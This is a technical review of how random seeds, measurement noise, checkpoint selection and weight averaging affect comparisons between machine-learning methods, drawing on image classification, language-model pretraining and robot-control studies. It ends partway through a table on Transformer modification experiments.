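In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) looked for unusually good and bad seeds. He trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. He repeated the experiment with 500 seeds and twice the training time. He also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each.

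The last column of the table gives the expected gap between the best and worst runs, assuming normally distributed scores with the measured SD.

| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy | SD | Best minus worst | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
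| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised Transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

The extreme seeds that Picard calls "black swans" are about as far apart as a normal distribution predicts. The gap between the best and worst runs grows with the number of runs, so the SD is more useful. Two runs chosen at random would differ by at least half a point about 8% of the time for the longer CIFAR-10 training, and well under 1% of the time on ImageNet.

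A lucky seed is therefore mainly a problem when someone selects it. Picard argues that researchers do this without noticing, because each small change to a model also changes the random outcome, and they keep the changes that seem to help. Reviewers may then favour the highest scores among the more than 10,000 papers submitted to major vision conferences each year. His experiments make this plausible but can't show how often it happens, since he didn't rerun any published comparisons. His CIFAR-10 networks were also only about as accurate as the best networks of 2016. The ImageNet runs shared pretrained weights, so scores might vary more when training from scratch.

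*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) tested whether the seed can reverse the order of two architectures, which Picard's later study did not. They trained ten image classifiers with ten seeds each on six datasets, varying the initial weights and the data order. A figure shows that the ranks of eight of the architectures changed greatly from trial to trial on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but were steadier on the harder CIFAR-100. MNIST error rates were mostly between 0.3% and 0.75%, so a handful of images could change the order.

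In the 2019 experiments, the comparison between ResNet and PreActResNet comes close to a module swap. These image networks differ mainly in whether each block applies normalisation and activation before or after its convolutions. The paper that introduced PreActResNet reported that it was better than ResNet. The 2019 trials tended to confirm this across the six datasets together, but ResNet sometimes did better on CIFAR-10 and was about level on CIFAR-100. These trials do not refute the original result, because they used networks of 18 and 101 layers, while the original used 110 to 1,001.

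The experiments left out some of the noise, because the data samples stayed fixed and each hyperparameter search ran only once. Ranks can also exaggerate instability, since two networks whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point may swap places often without any practical consequence.

Henderson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), they trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings on a simulated running task and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Five seeds can therefore mislead, but we can't tell how often from one split of ten runs. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent chose image classification partly because it is more controlled than reinforcement learning,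 so an unstable environment could not explain changes in rank.

### Real differences between networks, or luck with the test set

Picard noticed that the spread in accuracy across seeds did not shrink after the scores levelled off, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan, in the paper first known as *Calibrated Chaos*, concluded otherwise, because seeds that did well on one half of the CIFAR-10 test images had almost no advantage on the other half.

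Jordan also explains why test scores have to vary. In a task with two classes, cats and dogs, consider the images that a fraction q of all runs label "cat". Neural networks approximately satisfy class-wise calibration, which means that a fraction q of these images are cats. For an image in this group, the probability that it is a dog and a run labels it "cat" is q(1 − q). The probability that it is a cat and a run labels it "dog" is the same, so the error rate on these images is 2q(1 − q).

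Across runs, the answer to one image varies like a biased coin with variance q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the score on n images has this variance:

error rate / 2n

With a 5% error rate on 10,000 images, the formula gives a seed SD of about 0.16 points, even though no network is better than another. If all runs agreed on every image, they would all have to be right to be calibrated, so a calibrated network that makes errors must give different answers in different runs. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and its predictions matched the measured variation almost perfectly. For tasks with more classes, he proves only a lower limit on the variation.

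If test errors are independent, the variance of a score across seeds can't exceed the binomial formula p(1 − p)/N, so a larger spread suggests that the networks differ in quality. Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs had an SD of 0.20 points, below the binomial limit of 0.29, so test-set luck could explain their spread. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar for their 1,000 questions, which is too large for test-set luck to explain.

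Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller version had an SD of 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 on all possible examples, while nearly all the variation in the larger version reflected real differences between runs. ImageNet classifiers had an estimated SD of 0.034 points on new photographs of the kind they had trained on, but 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. A researcher who tests a module on unfamiliar data may therefore need more seeds than the standard benchmark would suggest.

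Jordan's main result means that retraining in search of a lucky seed is a waste of time for someone who only wants a good classifier, but comparing modules still takes more than one run of each. The difference in test accuracy between two runs of his CIFAR-10 network has an SD of 0.21 points. If a new module had the same noise and truly improved accuracy by 0.1 points, one run of each variant would rank them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. With ten runs of each, this falls to about 7%. These figures leave out the noise from the choice of test images.

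The new module may also make training less stable, so its scores can vary more between seeds than the baseline's. Jordan made training less stable by raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0. The SD on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in real quality increased fivefold, so a researcher who looked only at the test-set SD could easily have missed the instability.

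### Seeds in language-model pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, before any fine-tuning. To see how much this stage depends on the seed, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs to an existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed the initial weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences. Accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs.

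Both exceptions were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Their training loss (the error in predicting the next token) spiked, and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights started to look unusual long before the scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

Failures like these differ from ordinary seed noise because a single failed run can dominate the mean. If one run in five fails on average, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of three runs will fail. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so a new module with one failure in three runs is not necessarily less stable than a baseline with none. Individual scores are more useful here than a mean and an SD.

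Even runs with similar accuracy gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On two science quizzes, agreement settled at about 0.5. This fits Jordan's account, in which equally good networks get different questions wrong.

The *PolyPythias* models are small by current standards, and they all have the same architecture. The ten models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* were much larger, with 7 billion parameters each, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the intermediate checkpoints from those runs were not public. Some more recent papers use three to five seeds for at least part of their experiments.

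*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of initial weights from that of data order, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each kind of variation. The SD of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added up, the SD with both changed would be about 0.0105. The smaller observed value fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that a tiny disturbance can produce most of the usual variation. Five runs are too few to tell which source of variation is larger.

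Some teams instead rerun a model with the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimisers, reports rerunning two new methods once in each of four settings. The loss changed by at most 0.0029, and the new methods kept their lead. Such reruns are a useful check for accidents, but they do not test new initial weights or a new data order. One rerun per setting also gives only a rough idea of the noise that remains with the seed fixed.

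Many comparisons still use a single seed. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a method for distributed pretraining, uses one per configuration and uses the available compute for hyperparameter tuning. To indicate the noise, it refers to a related method whose loss had an SD of at most 0.011 over four seeds. With an SD of 0.011, the losses of two single runs of the same configuration would differ by 0.03 or more about 5% of the time. *SPICE* reports losses to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 would be weak evidence that one method is better.

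A few seeds can be enough when the loss is stable. With three seeds per setting, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* rules out a loss reduction of more than 0.0025 from one form of weight constraint in a 3.1-billion-parameter model. However, one of three runs with another form of constraint diverged at 1.3 billion parameters.

A large gain also takes fewer seeds to detect. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each cleaned dataset. The mean benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with SDs just under 0.004. The worst run on the better dataset beat the best run on the other, so one run on each would have been enough to identify the better dataset. The main comparison did use one run on each, and its gap of 0.0140 was about 14% larger than the 0.0123 gap between the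 five-run means.

Results are less consistent for pre-pretraining, which trains a model on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the method in several languages with three runs per setup. With 154-million-parameter models, the same setup sometimes led to more efficient learning than the baseline in one run and less efficient learning in another. Results for the larger models also varied considerably.

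*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found steadier effects in a 3-billion-parameter model, where the effect on each category of benchmark tasks had the same direction in all three seeds. The paper suggests that large training batches reduced the noise. Model size, language and the measure of success also differed between the two studies, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. Even in the larger model, the ability to retrieve text word for word was less stable, improving in two seeds and getting slightly worse in the third.

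### When the test itself is noisy

A score can also change when researchers test the same trained network twice. Reveron-Fonseca, who compared agents with and without memory in a grid world, separates this measurement noise from seed noise by dividing the variance of a score into four parts: real differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of some networks to do better on particular maps, and the noise when the same network plays the same map again. Repeated evaluations reduce only the last part.

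Measurement noise is especially large when each test requires a physical robot. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several control programs to put a green ball in a basket. One was SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. After training on 50 demonstrations, four SmolVLA runs with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. All four started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the order of the training examples and the random noise used in training.

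A score from ten attempts is imprecise. In twelve pairs of tests, Cowling ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Between the two tests, the number of successes changed by two on average, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at its pair's average success rate, so the first result on an arrangement did little to predict the second.

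Cowling did not retest SmolVLA itself, so its measurement noise has to be estimated from a model of chance. If all four seeds had the same true success rate of 52.5%, the variance of their success counts would be about 2.5. The observed variance was 8.25, more than three times as large, and an exact test gave a p-value of 0.022. If these estimates are taken at face value, measurement noise explains about 30% of the variance and real differences between seeds explain the rest.

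However, the 50-demonstration result was the most extreme of five for SmolVLA. Cowling also trained it on 12, 25, 100 and 200 demonstrations, and across all five amounts the counts varied only 1.6 times as much as chance predicts (p = 0.06). On that estimate, measurement noise accounts for about 60% of the variance. Results from real attempts can also vary more than independent coin flips would. One version of another program, Diffusion Policy, succeeded 7 times in 10 and then only twice when Cowling tested it again six days later.

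The recordings give better evidence that SmolVLA's seeds differed. The arm often never started moving, and a sensor log can detect this more reliably than ten attempts can measure overall skill. With 200 demonstrations, the arm failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts for the four seeds, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001). Once the arm had started, success did not detectably differ between seeds, but there were few attempts to compare.

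Whether more seeds or more tests would help more depends on how much of the noise comes from the seed and how much from measurement. If the 50-demonstration estimate is right, the average success rate over four seeds has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Testing each trained model 100 times instead of 10 would reduce it only to about 12, while training eight seeds and testing each 10 times would reduce it to about 10. But if measurement noise is larger than seed noise, as the results for all five amounts of data suggest, extra tests of the existing models would help more.

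## Scores late in training: averaging checkpoints or picking the best

A run that saves twenty checkpoints produces twenty scores, and researchers have to choose how to report them. The highest score overstates how good the network is, because it is usually high partly by chance. The mean of the last few checkpoints avoids this bias if researchers decide in advance how many to include. In two robotics studies that report both the highest score and the mean, the choice between them sometimes changed which of two methods looked better.

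### Why late scores keep moving

Because each training step uses one small batch of examples, its update contains some random error. While the learning rate stays high, these errors keep changing the weights, so neighbouring checkpoints differ slightly even after average performance has levelled off. As the learning rate falls towards zero, the weights settle and the scores usually become steadier.

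A slight difference in weights has a large effect on some scores. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert program that controls a simulated walking robot. The validation loss, which measured how closely a network predicted the expert's next action, fell smoothly, but the robot's reward, its score over an attempt of 1,000 steps, swung widely, even between consecutive training updates. One slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly different position, which affects the next action, so small differences can grow over an attempt.

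Block and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert demonstrations, a simulator and an expert without randomness, and the same type of network as the expert's. The swings continued even when every update used new demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Other architectures and stronger regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) did not help, but lower learning rates, larger batches and averaged weights did. These three changes all reduce the effect of random errors in the updates, which suggests that these errors cause the swings.

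The validation loss did not predict which checkpoints would walk well. Researchers have to test them by running the robot, and every score contains measurement noise because the number of attempts is limited.

### Why the best of twenty scores is too high

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 60%, and a researcher tests each one on 100 independent attempts. The standard deviation of a measured success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 69%, which is 9 points above the true rate purely by chance.

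The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of checkpoints and attempts.

| Checkpoints compared | Excess with 100 attempts each | Excess with 400 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 points | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 5.5 |

Training more seeds does not reduce this bias. The average of three runs' peak scores is still about 69%, and averaging a hundred runs would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. The mean of the last five checkpoints is 60% on average, with an SD of 2.2 points for a single run.

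If two variants have the same bias, it cancels when researchers subtract their scores, but the bias is often unequal. A variant with a true success rate of 95% can score at most 5 points too high, and taking the best of 20 scores raises its result by only about 3.6 points. A true difference of 35 points between this variant and the one at 60% would therefore appear to be about 29 points.

Less stable training also raises the peak. Suppose a second variant also averages 60%, but the true success rates of its checkpoints vary with an SD of 4.9 points. Its measured scores then have an SD of 6.9 points, and its peak is about 73% on average. It would beat the steadier variant by nearly 4 points at peak, although their averages are equal. About half of the 13-point gap between its peak and its average is real, because the checkpoint with the highest score probably is better than most of the others.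 On new attempts, that checkpoint would succeed about 66.5% of the time.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Researchers often test every checkpoint on the same starting positions, and neighbouring checkpoints behave alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the excess of the best of 20 falls from 9.1 to about 6.5 points. Correlation also reduces how much each checkpoint adds to an average.

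### Diffusion Policy: peak scores and last-ten averages

Diffusion Policy is a method for controlling robots. It starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until they form a sequence of movements. A neural network predicts the noise to remove, and *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests both a convolutional network and a Transformer for this. The comparison is close to a module swap, although the two networks had different training settings, such as weight decay. The paper also includes older methods, such as LSTM-GMM, which uses a recurrent network.

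For most of the simulated tasks, Chi and colleagues report both the peak score and the mean of the last ten checkpoints, each averaged over three seeds. In the experiments that gave the network exact object positions instead of camera images, training lasted 4,500 passes through the data with a checkpoint every 50 passes, so the peak is the best of about 90 checkpoints.

The table shows four comparisons in which the two scores lead to different conclusions. In ToolHang, a robot must hang up a tool, and in Transport, two robot arms must move objects. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score is the share of the target that the block covers. The scores for the other tasks are success rates.

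| Task and input | Methods compared | Peak scores | Last-ten means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHang, positions | LSTM-GMM and convolutional | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.31 and 0.30 |
| Push-T, positions | Convolutional and Transformer | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.79 |
| Transport, positions, demonstrators of mixed skill | LSTM-GMM and Transformer | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.20 and 0.35 |
| ToolHang, images | LSTM-GMM and Transformer | 0.68 and 0.76 | 0.49 and 0.47 |

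On ToolHang with object positions, LSTM-GMM leads the convolutional variant by 17 points at peak, but the two are nearly level on average. On Push-T, the convolutional and Transformer variants tie at peak, but the convolutional one is 12 points better on average. The Transformer can reach the same score but does not stay near it. The peak and average scores do not show whether its performance fluctuates or gets worse towards the end.

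Peak scores can also hide differences between methods when tasks are easy. On the two easiest tasks with object positions, every method except one reached a peak of 1.00, while the last-ten means of the same methods ranged from 0.81 to 1.00.

Chi and colleagues report in a footnote that a bug in their evaluation code made the experiments on ToolHang, Transport and three similar tasks use 22 starting conditions instead of the intended 50. They argue that this does not change their conclusion, because they evaluated all the methods in the same way. That is reasonable for large differences, such as the Transformer's average of 0.87 on ToolHang with object positions against 0.31 for LSTM-GMM, but less reassuring for the peak scores. At a true success rate of 30%, the SD of one checkpoint's score is 9.8 points with 22 attempts and 6.5 with 50. The bug therefore increases the upward bias in peak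 scores, and methods whose scores fluctuate more gain more from it.

The paper's headline average improvement of 46.9% involves another kind of selection. For each task, it compares the better of the two Diffusion Policy variants with the best older method. A user who had to choose one variant for all tasks would get a smaller improvement over the same baseline scores.

### BiGym 2.0: a reversal and a late decline

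In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for controlling a simulated humanoid robot in household tasks. They trained most methods with three seeds per task and tested each checkpoint on 100 attempts. Their main result is the mean score of the last five checkpoints, which they prefer because this rule is fixed in advance. They also report the average peak score over about 20 checkpoints, but warn that choosing a peak uses the test attempts to select the model.

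On the task of moving a plate between two racks, ACT, which uses a Transformer to imitate human demonstrations, had a higher peak score than Diffusion Policy, 70.0% to 67.3%. Diffusion Policy had the higher last-five mean, 61.7% to 60.1%. Neither result shows that one method is better. The standard errors of the last-five means are about 1 point for ACT and 4 for Diffusion Policy, so the 1.6-point difference is well within the noise.

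The comparison is further complicated because Zhang and colleagues evaluated Diffusion Policy with averaged weights but ACT with ordinary weights. They trained both at a constant learning rate, and averaging often improves a network trained this way and makes its scores steadier. Diffusion Policy had the smallest average difference between peak and last-five mean, at 5.5 points, but the experiment can't show how much of that stability comes from the method rather than the averaging. Its weight average also covers roughly the last 10,000 updates, about twice the distance between checkpoints, so its last five scores are probably more alike than ACT's. Testing ACT with averaged weights too would help separate the two effects.

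The reversal was much larger on the task of closing a dishwasher. DEAS, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, led Diffusion Policy by 97.0% to 60.3% at peak but trailed it by 27.2% to 50.9% on the last-five mean. Measurement noise cannot explain DEAS's 70-point drop, because if its true success rate had been 27.2% throughout training, its best score in 20 independent tests would have been about 36%.

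Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a real decline late in training. If they are right, the last-five mean reflected a fault in the trained networks as well as smoothing out noise. The scores may instead have swung widely between checkpoints, because this task always starts from the same position and a small change in the weights may alter the outcome of many attempts at once. A plot of all the checkpoint scores would show whether they declined steadily or swung.

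The other tasks show that the bias can be smaller than the independent calculation suggests. When the robot had to reach two targets at once, ACT's last-five mean was 29.9% and its peak was 3.1 points higher. Twenty independent tests at that success rate would put the peak about 8.5 points above the mean. All the checkpoints ran from the same 100 starting positions, so they probably succeeded and failed on many of the same ones. Early checkpoints may also have been too weak to produce the peak score.

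The paper lists nine-task averages of both scores for four methods, and their order was the same on both: ACT, Diffusion Policy, CQN-AS (another reinforcement-learning method) and DEAS.

### Checkpoint noise as a guide to seed noise

Training large language models with several seeds is expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure of noise. They define a benchmark's noise as the SD of a model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores:

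noise = SD of the last n scores / mean of the last n scores

They define the benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, divided by the group's mean score. The ratio of signal to noise is high when the models' scores differ by much more than one model's score changes between checkpoints.

To compare this measure with seed noise, they trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten more with different data orders. For each benchmark, they averaged the last 20 checkpoint scores of every run and calculated how much these averages varied between runs. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between runs, with a squared correlation (R²) across benchmarks of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. The R² between checkpoint noise and the variation between checkpoints over all of training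 was 0.95.

These correlations support using checkpoint noise to identify noisy benchmarks, but not using checkpoints in place of seeds. A correlation across benchmarks can be high even if seed noise is much larger or smaller than checkpoint noise, and a short test may increase both. All checkpoints of one run share the same seed, so a lead that lasts for thirty checkpoints can still come from one lucky seed.

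### How much score averaging helps a decision

Heineman and colleagues also tested whether less noisy scores lead to better decisions. Developers often train small models on several collections of text (corpora), then train a large model on the best one. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora that the small and large models rank in the same order. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

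Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626), while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with decision accuracy. A benchmark can have very steady scores and still fail to distinguish good models from bad ones.

Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints improved decisions slightly. In one experiment, researchers used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with one billion, based on the average score over all 30 tasks. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 68.9% with the final checkpoints and 71.3% when they averaged checkpoint scores for both the small and large models, a gain of about seven pairs out of 300.

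Averaging had a less consistent effect on individual tasks than the paper's text suggests. The text states that averaging improved decision accuracy "in all but two tasks", but the full results table shows that, with averaging for both model sizes, accuracy rose on 12 tasks, fell on 6 and did not change on 12. The unchanged tasks include all the mathematics and coding tests, whose values are identical to two decimal places however the researchers averaged. These tasks provide little evidence for or against averaging.

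The 68.9% and 71.3% come from bits-per-byte, a score based on probabilities. With ordinary scores such as accuracy, averaging raised the 30-task result much more, from 62.2% to 77.3%, but no single task changed by more than 2.3 points. The paper does not explain this contrast, so the 15-point gain may not be typical.

Averaging also helped predict a large model's score from the scores of small models. The paper reports a smaller prediction error on 20 of the 30 tasks, though its table shows 19 smaller errors, 10 larger ones and one tie. Most changes were small, but on one set of artificial mathematics problems the error rose from 27 to 84 percentage points.

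The researchers also ranked partly trained models, and a running average of scores nearly always predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's score did.

All these experiments compare training corpora. Two versions of a module may differ by less than two corpora do, and their ranking may change differently with model size. The results are a reason to average late scores when comparing versions of a module, but researchers cannot infer from the 2.4-point gain how much averaging would help in that case.

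### Replacing accuracy with bits-per-byte

Changing the metric had a larger effect than averaging checkpoints. Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, so a small improvement in the model may leave the score unchanged or flip several answers at once. Bits-per-byte is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the number of bytes in that answer. Lower is better.

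Using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues compared bits-per-byte with the usual score for each task. The 30-task average rose in decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7%. The improvement was greatest on tasks that small models can hardly do:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
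|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |

The paper reports better decisions on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, but this figure includes 2 on which decision accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy rose on 25 and fell on 3. The largest fall, from 64.7% to 55.0%, was on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

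The paper defines decision accuracy using the same metric for the small and large models, in this case bits-per-byte. A decision accuracy of 90% on Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predict which large model will give more probability to the correct solutions. This result doesn't establish which large model will solve more problems. For a module swap, bits-per-byte can detect a difference that accuracy misses, but researchers still need to check whether the difference affects the task they care about.

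Adding questions helped most benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little beyond that. A set of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a science quiz, had less checkpoint noise than an automatically generated benchmark with about 30,000. Checkpoint noise comes partly from real changes in the network, which more questions cannot average out.

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

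The simplest form of weight averaging takes n checkpoints from one run and gives them equal weight:

averaged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the weights of the n checkpoints. Izmailov and colleagues helped to popularise this idea in 2018 as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). An exponential moving average (EMA) instead updates a running average throughout training:

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × current weights

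A value of γ close to 1 gives the average a long memory. Diffusion Policy in the household-robot comparison used 0.9999.

Developers of language models now often merge checkpoints during pretraining. *Extra-Merge* (2026) describes a common method that averages the latest checkpoints at regular intervals. The paper's baseline weights the checkpoints equally, because this gave a lower and steadier validation loss than exponential averaging.

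Weight averaging works partly because it imitates a falling learning rate. Suppose a researcher averages four consecutive checkpoints. All four contain the updates made before the first checkpoint, so the average includes those updates in full. Only three contain the updates made between the first and second checkpoints, so the average includes three-quarters of those. It includes half of the next group of updates and a quarter of the last. The effect is similar to lowering the learning rate linearly after the first checkpoint.

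The match is only approximate, because a network trained with smaller steps would have passed through different weights and received different updates. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection and derives averaging coefficients that imitate several learning-rate schedules.

Averaging checkpoints can help a lot while the learning rate is high. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) tested two forms of averaging on AlgoPerf, a set of tasks for comparing training methods. Networks with averaged weights reached the target score in, on average, 78% of the steps that the baseline optimiser needed.

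*Nemotron 3 Super* reports a similar benefit for a language model with 120 billion parameters. While the learning rate was constant, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones on the average of 12 benchmarks. During the final fifth of training, when the learning rate fell, the difference shrank until the scores largely coincided. The reported gain may be slightly too high, because the developers tried three merge lengths at each point in training and reported the best result.

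Merging checkpoints let the developers preview the model's quality without separate runs that lowered the learning rate. The developers estimate that this could save up to about 16% of total training computation. However, merging approximates the effect of short learning-rate declines better than that of long ones. In experiments with a smaller model, merging gave better results than lowering the learning rate over about 500 billion tokens, but not better than lowering it over 1 or 1.5 trillion.

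### Comparisons before and after the learning rate falls

The learning rate affects which checkpoints researchers can compare. *EvoLM* (2025) trained language models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete learning-rate schedules and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The intermediate checkpoints were consistently worse, partly because their learning rate had not yet fallen. A new module's finished run would therefore have an unfair advantage over an intermediate checkpoint of a longer baseline run, even with the same amount of training data.

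Lowering the learning rate can reverse the ranking of training runs. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared runs with different batch sizes and peak learning rates. At one batch size, the run with a peak rate of 0.0008 had the best loss before the learning rate fell and the worst at the end. The run with a peak rate of 0.003 went from eighth to first. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate more, which hides some of the progress until the rate falls. If a new module works best at a higher learning rate than the baseline, a comparison halfway through training may therefore underestimate it.

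Rankings do not always change this much. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) studied how long learning-rate warmup should last. Lowering the rate at the end of training mostly preserved the ranking of the warmup durations. However, the experiment used one seed and a 100-million-parameter model, and it compared durations only at the same peak learning rate. It therefore excluded differences in peak learning rate, the most likely cause of the reversals in *ArchSpace*.

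*Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) keeps the learning rate constant so that differences between checkpoints reflect the amount of training and not their position in a learning-rate schedule. It uses an exponential average of the weights to get some of the benefit of a decaying rate. This suits a study of how a model develops, but the variant that scores best this way may not be the best after the learning rate has fully decayed.

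All variants in a module swap need the same averaging method, window and learning-rate schedule, since a gain of 2 to 4 points from merging checkpoints is larger than many claimed gains from new modules. Even with these matched, averaging can still help one variant more than the other, for example if the new module makes the weights fluctuate more. Reporting results with and without averaging for both variants shows whether the module's advantage depends on averaging.

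### Choosing between the final, averaged and selected checkpoint

The final checkpoint is suitable when each run lowers the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training and the final model is the one people will use. An average of earlier scores would then describe networks that had not finished training. The final score is still one measurement of one run, so the comparison needs enough test examples and several seeds.

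A last-k mean is a more suitable measure of a variant's performance near the planned end of training when the learning rate stays constant or each test is noisy. Researchers should choose k and the distance between checkpoints before they see the scores, and check that performance has levelled off. If a variant is still gaining one point per checkpoint, the mean of its last five scores is two points below its final score, which puts it at a disadvantage against a baseline that has levelled off.

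Choosing a checkpoint on validation data suits a user who would stop training early or select a model before using it. Selection is then part of the training procedure, so both variants need the same number of candidates and the same validation effort. The researcher chooses a checkpoint using the validation examples and measures its score on separate test examples. In the earlier example with 20 equally good checkpoints, this gives an average test score of 60% instead of 69%. For DEAS on the dishwasher task, choosing on validation data would probably give a much higher score than the last-five mean, because a user could stop before the decline.

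The validation score also has to predict the behaviour of interest, which the loss failed to do for the walking robot. The alternative is to test every checkpoint in action, which is easy in a simulator, but testing 20 checkpoints 100 times each on a physical robot takes 2,000 attempts. In their Push-T experiment on a real robot, Chi and colleagues trained every method for 12 hours and used the last checkpoint, except for one method with unstable training, for which they chose the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on the training data.

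## Many modifications tested in one codebase: the Transformer studies of 2021 and 2026

Two large studies, from 2021 and 2026, each trained many proposed Transformer modules in one codebase with one shared recipe, and found that most brought no clear improvement. Each study compared all its modules with the same few baseline runs, so a baseline run that scored poorly by chance could make many modules look better at once. The 2026 study reports two gains that remain significant after correction for testing 19 modifications, but one of them comes from a single run and is no longer significant once the uncertainty of the noise floor is included.

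### About 40 modifications and a fixed recipe

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why so few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer were widely used. They reimplemented about 40 of them, some in several versions. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and two stacks of blocks, one for the input and one for the output. With a few exceptions, they tried to match each variant to the baseline in either parameter count or computation.

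The researchers kept the hyperparameters fixed, except that they changed the optimiser for two initialisation methods. They trained every variant five times for 65,536 steps, an eighth of the full length, and reported the mean and SD of this early loss. They took the final loss from one full-length run of each variant. They then fine-tuned the variants on SuperGLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests), XSum (one-sentence summaries) and WebQuestions (factual questions). They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

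Some of the modifications changed the activation function, a nonlinear operation in the middle of the feed-forward layer. The baseline uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GeLU is a smoother version of ReLU. SwiGLU multiplies the input by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth function and multiplies the two entry by entry. The researchers tested all three with two ways of encoding token positions.

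| Position encoding | Activation | Early loss (five runs, ± SD) | Final loss (one run) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | ReLU (baseline) | 2.182 ± 0.005 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| Relative | GeLU | 2.179 ± 0.003 | 1.838 | 75.79 |
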